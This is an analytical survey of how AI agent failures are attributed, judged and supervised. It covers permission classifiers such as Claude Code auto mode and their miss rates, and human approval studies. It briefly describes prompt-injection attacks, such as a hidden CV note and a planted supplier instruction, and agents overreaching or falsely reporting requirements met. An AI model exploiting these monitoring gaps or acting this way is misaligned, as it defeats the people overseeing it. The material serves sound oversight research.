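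Scores pooled across short and long logs obscure how hard the long ones are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested DuoTrace, a filter that picks out unusual steps before a model looks for the cause of the failure. *FALAT* (2026) searches along dependencies between steps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, only prompted recent models. The table separates short logs (at most ten steps) from long ones.

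| Method on Who&When | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each measure (2025) | 54.3% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT | 73.0% | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| DuoTrace with the method CORRECT | 72.4% | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |

Finding the faulty step in a long log has improved about fourfold but still fails about two times in three. The ranking of the 2026 methods is uncertain because their tests differed. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, on which the older Claude Opus 4.8 found one more step than Opus 5.

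An approximate location may be enough for someone who will read the record anyway. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the model GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log at once, and came within three steps in 68.5%. With DeFA, the same model reached 52.7% and 71.7%, so DeFA's advantage shrinks from 34.8 percentage points to 3.2 when errors of up to three steps are accepted. Scoring well with this tolerance is easy on short runs, however, because three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step log.

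Errors that researchers inject into a run are easier to find. On 300 such runs from Who&When Pro, GLM-5.2 found the exact step containing the error in 69.7% of cases without DeFA and 80.3% with it. An injected error probably stands out from an otherwise sound run. *BLADE* (2026) also had to remove metadata that revealed where the errors were, and a test that leaves such metadata in could inflate scores.

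Better records help too. Chen and colleagues tested judges on 220 failures with complete records. A judge agent that could look things up in the record found the decisive step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when the researchers hid what the agents had read and how the system was configured. Letting the judge restart runs and test corrections raised the score to 33%. FAMAS, an earlier method that compares repeated runs of the same task, found the step in 41.4% of the long Who&When logs, according to the DuoTrace comparison. This is higher than any long-log score in the table, but FAMAS did poorly on short logs.

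None of these methods can be expected to reach 100%, because human experts don't fully agree on the answer. In the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues, agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The labels can also make a method look better than it is. In the runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without using the record, because the labelling convention marks the last step as the failure when a run stops too early. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did little better than chance. They suggest reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other data.

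### Model judges

A company with thousands of agent runs a day can't have people read every record, so it uses a language model, called a judge, to look for failures or broken rules. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in one investigation. Some harnesses also use a model to review actions before executing them, but a judge that reads finished records can only report problems after they happen.

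A judge may seem to detect failures that don't appear in the text it reads. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, injected single faults into correct runs and labelled all 400 records exactly. A fairly small judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs. It flagged the matching clean runs equally often because their text was identical, so it had not detected any of these faults.

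Mohammadi therefore recommends taking the judge's detection rate and subtracting the share of matching clean runs that it also flags. For faults that changed the outcome, the apparent detection rate was 84%, but the difference was only 39 percentage points. For faults that left the outcome intact, the rate was 45% and the difference was about 5 points.

A judge may miss the problem even when it is given the whole record. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists possible blind spots, including wrong values in a tool call, calls to tools that don't exist and a preference for longer runs. In the kettle record, a judge would have to detect the words "page 1 of 2" in the result of step 2.

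Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to judge whether each of 660 runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Since 596 had failed, it was right about nine times in ten even though it gave almost every run the same verdict. When they ranked the runs by the probability of failure the model assigned, a randomly chosen failure ranked above a randomly chosen success 43% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tried only one judge with one prompt, but cite a related study in which none of five judges with five prompts exceeded 65%.

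Their own detector did better, at 79%. It compares the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, with those from successful runs. This requires access to the model's internals, which the shop owner doesn't have if she rents a commercial model.

Judges also miss many failures in real use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared model judges with human review of agents that handle transactions in production, and found that the judges caught about one defect in five. It argues that companies should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality they report. If a judge with that catch rate correctly reports 20 defects, the true number is closer to 100. Checking the database avoids such misses, but it doesn't show where the run went wrong.

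### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose the supplier of the shop's agent has a judge read 10,000 runs from many shops each day, and the agent paid an unauthorized refund in ten of them. The judge flags 90% of those ten runs and only 2% of the clean ones.

The judge will flag nine of the ten bad runs, plus about 200 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only nine of the 209 alarms, about 4%, are real. In general, if a share b of runs is bad, and the judge flags a share r of bad runs and a share f of clean ones, the share of alarms that are real is br / (br + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, most alarms are false.

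Catching all ten bad runs instead of nine would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, since it would still be only ten out of 210. Reducing false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of clean runs would help much more, because nine of about 19 alarms would then be real. The original judge is still useful for deciding what to read first, since a reviewer can find nine of the ten bad runs by reading 209 runs instead of 10,000. An alarm alone doesn't justify suspending an agent or accusing a customer. Naagarajan and Streif similarly recommend using such monitors to rank runs for human review.

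The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the number of failures. If the judge's false alarm rate were 2.1% instead of 2%, clean runs alone would produce about 210 alarms, more than the total in the example. The supplier would need to know this rate extremely precisely to estimate failures from alarms. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may be wrong for another. The paper does not yet include tests of its method with live judges on real agent evaluations.

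It recommends having people audit a random sample in which every run has a known chance of selection. A simple random sample of 300 runs would miss all ten bad runs about three times in four. The supplier could instead read a large share of the flagged runs and a small share of the rest, then weight the results according to each run's chance of selection. This directs most of the reading to suspicious runs and still gives an estimate of what the judge misses.

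### Causes, motives and repairs

A record contains only what the harness stored. If the payment company had confirmed a refund and then lost it in its own system, the agent's record would show no error. If the supplier's notice had listed the wrong batch, the agent could have carried out every step correctly and customers would still keep unsafe kettles. The owner can discover these errors only by checking outside sources, as the annotators did when they visited the websites.

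The reason for an action is also hard to establish. If the agent refunds £180 against a £50 limit, the record shows the action and the instruction it received, but not whether the model overlooked, misread or disregarded the limit. The model's written reasoning can suggest an answer, but that text is another output and may not describe what produced the action.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues illustrates how a model's answers can miss information present in its internal activations. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models that were judging failed runs from their logs. On short logs, the classifier for one Qwen model found the decisive step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the model's own answers with the best prompt. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may partly have learned where the labels usually fall.

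People can only guess at a repair's effect until they repeat the run. *DoVer* (2025) treats a cause inferred from a log as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the suspected step and rerunning the system from there. This requires saved states to restart from, and adding them to an existing system took considerable engineering work.

A single successful rerun proves little, because the agent's actions vary from run to run. If the agent completes the recall correctly 60% of the time without any repair, it will succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time. The owner needs repeated runs with and without the change. She can run them on the test copy of the shop, with enough invented orders to fill a second page.

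## Usage data on autonomy and approvals

The companies that supply agents can observe how closely people supervise them in ordinary use, because the companies' servers process the tool calls. Repeated runs on a test copy don't show this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage data from late 2025 and early 2026.

The study uses two sources. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides whole sessions, which show when the agent started, when it stopped and who stopped it, but nearly all of that work is programming. The public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. Anthropic could study only single tool calls in the API data because it had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying records,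 so a Claude model did most of the classification.

### How long agents work alone

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same throughout, so autonomy grew only in a tiny share of turns.

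Duration is also a rough measure of autonomy, because it can fall without any increase in supervision. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that divides its work among several helpers has shorter turns.

### Approvals and interruptions

At the time, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could switch to full auto-approval, and those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

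Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A shop owner who approves every refund rarely needs to interrupt her agent, while one who lets it act without approval has to step in when she sees it going wrong.

This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The analysis also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. The curve therefore starts with all users but ends with only these very heavy ones, who may have preferred auto-approval all along.

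The interruption rate doesn't show what share of the agent's errors people noticed, because many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to request approval. Such a stop can protect the shop owner even when she isn't watching, for example if the agent asks before refunding £180. But the counts don't show whether the agent asked at the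 right moments, since an agent that asks ten needless questions could still delete a database without asking.

### One million tool calls

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API, nearly half of them in software engineering. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. In 73% of calls, a person seemed to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

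The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for one from the agent's supervisor. The figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

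If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, 100 calls have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one irreversible action. But real calls are not independent. A customer service agent sends emails all day, while an agent that analyses sales figures may never do anything irreversible. If all the irreversible calls came from a tenth of sessions, the other 90% would contain none, even though the average per call would still be 0.8%. The study's data don't show how irreversible calls are spread across sessions, because calls aren't linked into sessions. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily harmful, since most emails to customers are fine.

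Sampling by call gives long jobs more weight. A coding agent that edits a thousand files counts as much as a hundred agents that make ten calls each. Sampling by call also hides harm that comes from a combination of actions. The shop agent routinely looks up customers' addresses and sends emails, but emailing a customer's address to a stranger is a leak.

Claude also scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, using its general judgement rather than fixed criteria. Anthropic treats the scores as useful only for comparison. Most calls scored low on risk. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades were real.

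### Whether agents get too little latitude

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already work for longer. Among its staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also contrasts turns of about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks of nearly five hours.

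This evidence doesn't establish the overhang. Better models could also produce a smooth rise if people take time to give them harder work. The staff figures show fewer interventions and better results, as one would expect if the agent had simply improved. METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans, at a 50% success rate for the model, and Anthropic says the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

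The data support the conclusion that most turns are short and that a small group of people lets agents run for much longer. They aren't enough to judge how much freedom is sensible, because they don't compare results when people give an agent more or less freedom on the same tasks, and because the answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when customers delegate more to it, and outsiders can't check the records.

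The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell agents, found that tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. This suggests that agents are doing more, but the figures don't show how closely people watch them.

### Why products replaced approval prompts

Users rarely refuse approval prompts, which are meant to let them stop a harmful action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when asked about a whole approach.

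A 97% approval rate could reflect carelessness, but an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. An Anthropic experiment with planted dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. Paid testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the company's classifier blocked 89%.

Many users had also stopped reviewing actions. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. These rules often allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. The burden of prompts also grows with use, and Anthropic's *Claude Code expertise* reports average use of 20 hours a week.

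Action classifiers are meant to replace both the ignored prompts and the missing checks. A model reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, without waiting for a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's version, auto mode, began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

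The change also affects routines, which run unattended. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users can't choose the permission mode for routines. Those on Anthropic's cloud start in auto mode wherever it is available.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Suppose the shop owner asks Claude Code to tidy up her website's code.

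1. Before the agent reads a file, a web page or a tool's output, a separate check scans it for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's context.
2. The agent requests an action. If the action only reads or searches, or a narrow rule set by the user covers it, the harness allows it immediately. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
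3. The harness also allows edits to files inside the project, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, lets the owner review them afterwards.
4. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking.
5. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
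6. The harness executes allowed actions. After a block, it sends the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is there to ask, it ends the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to win approval, and text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks useful facts. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

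The classifier also has to judge what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), she may mean only the copies on her computer. Deleting them from the shared server as well could destroy someone else's work, so the classifier should block that deletion.

### Error rates over 10,000 actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (the false-positive rate). The classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders (the false-negative rates).

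The effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Anthropic gives no figure for this, so the table uses two assumed values, together with the 17% rate.

| Of 10,000 actions | If 100 are dangerous | If 10 are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 40 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 83 | 8 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 17 | 2 |

With 100 dangerous actions, about two thirds of the blocks are correct. With ten, only about one in six is correct, for the same reason that most of a judge's alarms are false when failures are rare. A mistaken block usually does little harm here, because the agent tries another way and the user may not notice.

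The second stage keeps the number of mistaken blocks low. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 840 in the left-hand column, but would miss only about seven dangerous ones, compared with 17 when both stages are used. Anthropic thus accepted the additional misses to avoid blocking so many harmless actions.

With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. They were cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

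Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination. On artificial attacks by Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes one customer who does this, an engineer at the software company Gusto who still checks each action by hand when he works on production systems.

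### Tests outside Anthropic

Results are much worse when requests are deliberately unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by Ji and colleagues, in which the agent took 253 actions on tasks that varied in how much the agent could affect and how risky its environment was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones.

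Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. It missed 64 of those that did, a miss rate of 70.3%. The other 51 missed actions took routes that auto mode allows without review. The overall miss rate of 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were built to be ambiguous. But owners do give vague instructions, such as "sort out the kettle recall".

A command's effects may also be hard to predict from its text. For example, a developer can ask an agent to run a project's standard clean-up command, but a file in the project determines what that command deletes. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

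In Claude Code with auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy, records what changes and shows this to a model that decides whether to keep the result. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the matching harmless tasks. Both systems used the same agent and the same reviewing model, neither of them Anthropic's, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the commercial product. The comparison still shows how much it helps a reviewing model to see a command's effects. Caper wouldn't work for a refund, because rolling back the copy can't return the money.

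Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models themselves provided nearly all of this protection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, would like more independent confirmation. He accepts that classifiers are better than constant approval prompts, but describes an attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second program that secretly steals data. He prefers to limit what an agent can access.

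### Cursor and Codex

Other coding products made similar changes. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a small model reviews actions that allowlists and the sandbox don't already cover. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

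Cursor's 4% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%. Cursor's figure is the share of all reviewed actions that were blocked, rightly or wrongly, while Anthropic's is the share of harmless actions that were wrongly blocked. A block rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier that blocked actions at random could also block 4% of them. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled cases from its own developers' work, plus artificial dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no false-positive or false-negative rates.

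Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files before it decides, so it can check what a script does before the agent runs it. This addresses part of the problem that Wu and colleagues found, but hostile text in a file could reach the classifier, which Anthropic wanted to avoid.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox, where the agent can act freely. A second agent reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents this as a middle way between frequent approval prompts and full access. OpenAI says that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Sessions stop less often because the reviewer answers in the user's place and approves nearly everything, so neither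 figure measures how good its decisions are.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer should block, including searches for credentials, transfers of private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. But the reviewer doesn't check commands that the sandbox already permits, so an agent that can write to a project folder can also delete the owner's only copy of her website there without a review. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

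### Output and review at one software company

Classifiers check an agent's actions before the harness executes them, and companies also review the finished work. In software, they usually do this through pull requests, which colleagues can comment on, reject or merge into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The paper's main estimate of the increase linked to AI use is lower, a factor of 1.46. This estimate compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month.

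Quality didn't obviously drop with the extra output. The share of pull requests that merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) earlier changes stayed about the same. In the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

Meanwhile, human review became much thinner. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half.

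| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share without any human review thus rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers avoided AI-written changes in particular. After adjusting for author, month and size, they found that these changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

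Across a wider range of organisations, pull requests with signs of AI use got somewhat less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

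The results from He and colleagues are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that human review was unnecessary. Automated review expanded at the same time, so the company didn't test what happens without any review. The merge rate is a weak check because reviewers who approve more easily will also let more faulty changes through. Changes are reverted only if someone notices a fault, and lighter review may leave more faults unnoticed. Neither measure captures security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

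The result is also hard to apply outside software. A developer can revert a bad change because version control keeps the old code, but the shop owner may have to ask a customer to return money her agent paid by mistake.

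## Studies of people supervising agents

A supervisor can prevent an agent's mistake only if she notices it, understands it and still has time to stop it. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Suppose the shop's agent is about to email the kettle supplier a list of recalled orders that includes customers' home addresses. The owner may never open the file. She may see the addresses but assume that the supplier needs them. Or she may recognise the leak only after the agent has sent the email.

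An approval prompt is useful mainly because it holds the agent's email until the supervisor answers. A log that the supervisor reads in the evening can help explain a leak, but only after it has happened.

### Research on earlier automation

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her first irony: the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that designers automate the easy parts of the job, which can make the remaining parts harder. If the shop's agent handles every routine refund, the owner sees only the disputed ones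 and gradually forgets what an ordinary claim looks like.

Later research named two of the difficulties. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Their vigilance, or ability to stay attentive, also tends to decline during a long watch in which almost nothing happens. Adding a person to an automated system therefore doesn't guarantee better results. In a review of 106 experiments, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

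In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in 303 people who worked with agents. The researchers gave participants ordinary goals, such as choosing the best job candidate, and avoided any hint that the study was about security. They had compromised the agent in all nine scenarios, for example with a hidden note in a CV that biased its recommendation.

Although 75.3% of participants had felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI, only 8.6% (about 26 people) noticed an attack, and 2.7% (about eight) correctly identified one. The gap between the last two figures suggests that some people sensed a problem without understanding it. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Li and colleagues recommend warnings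 that interrupt the work and are easy to check. The attacks were designed to be hard to see, so people may notice ordinary mistakes more often.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt directs attention to a particular action, but that action may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the user can't tell from the request alone that the file contains raw invoice rows.

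The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
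| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last interface shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer must decide whether this breaks the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The short description left out the user's original instruction, so some of the 55% probably reflects missing facts rather than carelessness. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either interface.

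An owner would probably do worse than this in daily use, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and the volunteers had good reason to check carefully. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and she judged as accurately as the volunteers did with the best interface, she would have a 76% chance of catching it. She would also refuse about 14 of the 99 harmless requests and spend 55 minutes reviewing all 100, which few shop owners would keep doing.

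*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the harness approved actions automatically, for instance because the user had switched off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A clear description doesn't help if the person likes the idea. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went further, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

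- **Approval of every action.** People answered 18 prompts and approved 40.3% of the overreach.
- **Review by a model.** The model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People approved 46.1% of the overreach.
- **Standing rules.** People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They answered 10.9 prompts on average, and about 60% of the overreach went ahead.

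The reviewing model flagged every unnecessary action, but people still allowed almost half of them. Standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions, but only ten of 35 people chose it.

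Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it. But people can extend an agent's authority by approving an action, and many participants may have welcomed the extra help. Of those who approved every action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain in this way why 35% let it read private messages, although no one's real messages were at risk. The study is therefore better evidence that people readily grant extra permissions than that they fail to notice overreach. Participants also reported feeling very much in control under all three arrangements, so an owner's feeling of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects her.

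### Plans, summaries and records

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI involves the user before and during the work as well as at approval prompts. The agent first drafts a plan in plain language, and the user edits and accepts it before anything runs (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). For example, an employee who wants a shuttle to work can correct the booking link in the plan, take over the browser to choose another seat, and approve the booking at the end.

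The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions tell it to interrupt the user only for clarification or after other agents have failed at a step. The developers settled on this rule through informal use because they had no reliable data on when an agent should interrupt.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none got the correct answer. A sensible plan doesn't prevent this kind of error, and an approval prompt wouldn't normally cover it, since estimating a price has no outside effect.

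In a second study, 12 employees used three kinds of summary to judge an agent's finished answers. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was paired with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

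The researchers then linked a checklist to the full record and compared this design with Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Another 12 people each judged four answers with each design, and half of the answers were wrong. The new design raised overall accuracy from 72.9% to 77.1%. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either design. The whole gain came from participants accepting all 24 correct answers with the new design, compared with 22 with the ordinary record.

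With the new design, people who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but it gives a good reason to measure how many errors people catch separately from their speed and confidence.

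Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents on websites with manipulative designs, which steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Human oversight helped avoid the manipulation, but it also increased people's mental effort and narrowed their attention.

### When to bring a person in

If the owner checks the kettle recall only at the end, an error in the first step may force the agent to repeat everything, but if she checks every step, she may as well do the work herself. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. Its model places checkpoints to minimize the total expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing later steps. In a five-step example where the early steps are the least reliable, the schedule has the user check those steps closely and lets the last two run without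 a check between them.

One study compared scheduled checkpoints with a single check at the end. Its 48 participants tried both while supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

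The model counts only time, and the comparison doesn't show that people missed fewer errors. A refund to the wrong person costs the shop money however quickly the agent redoes the step, so the owner should also put a checkpoint before every irreversible payment, even where the schedule omits one to save time.

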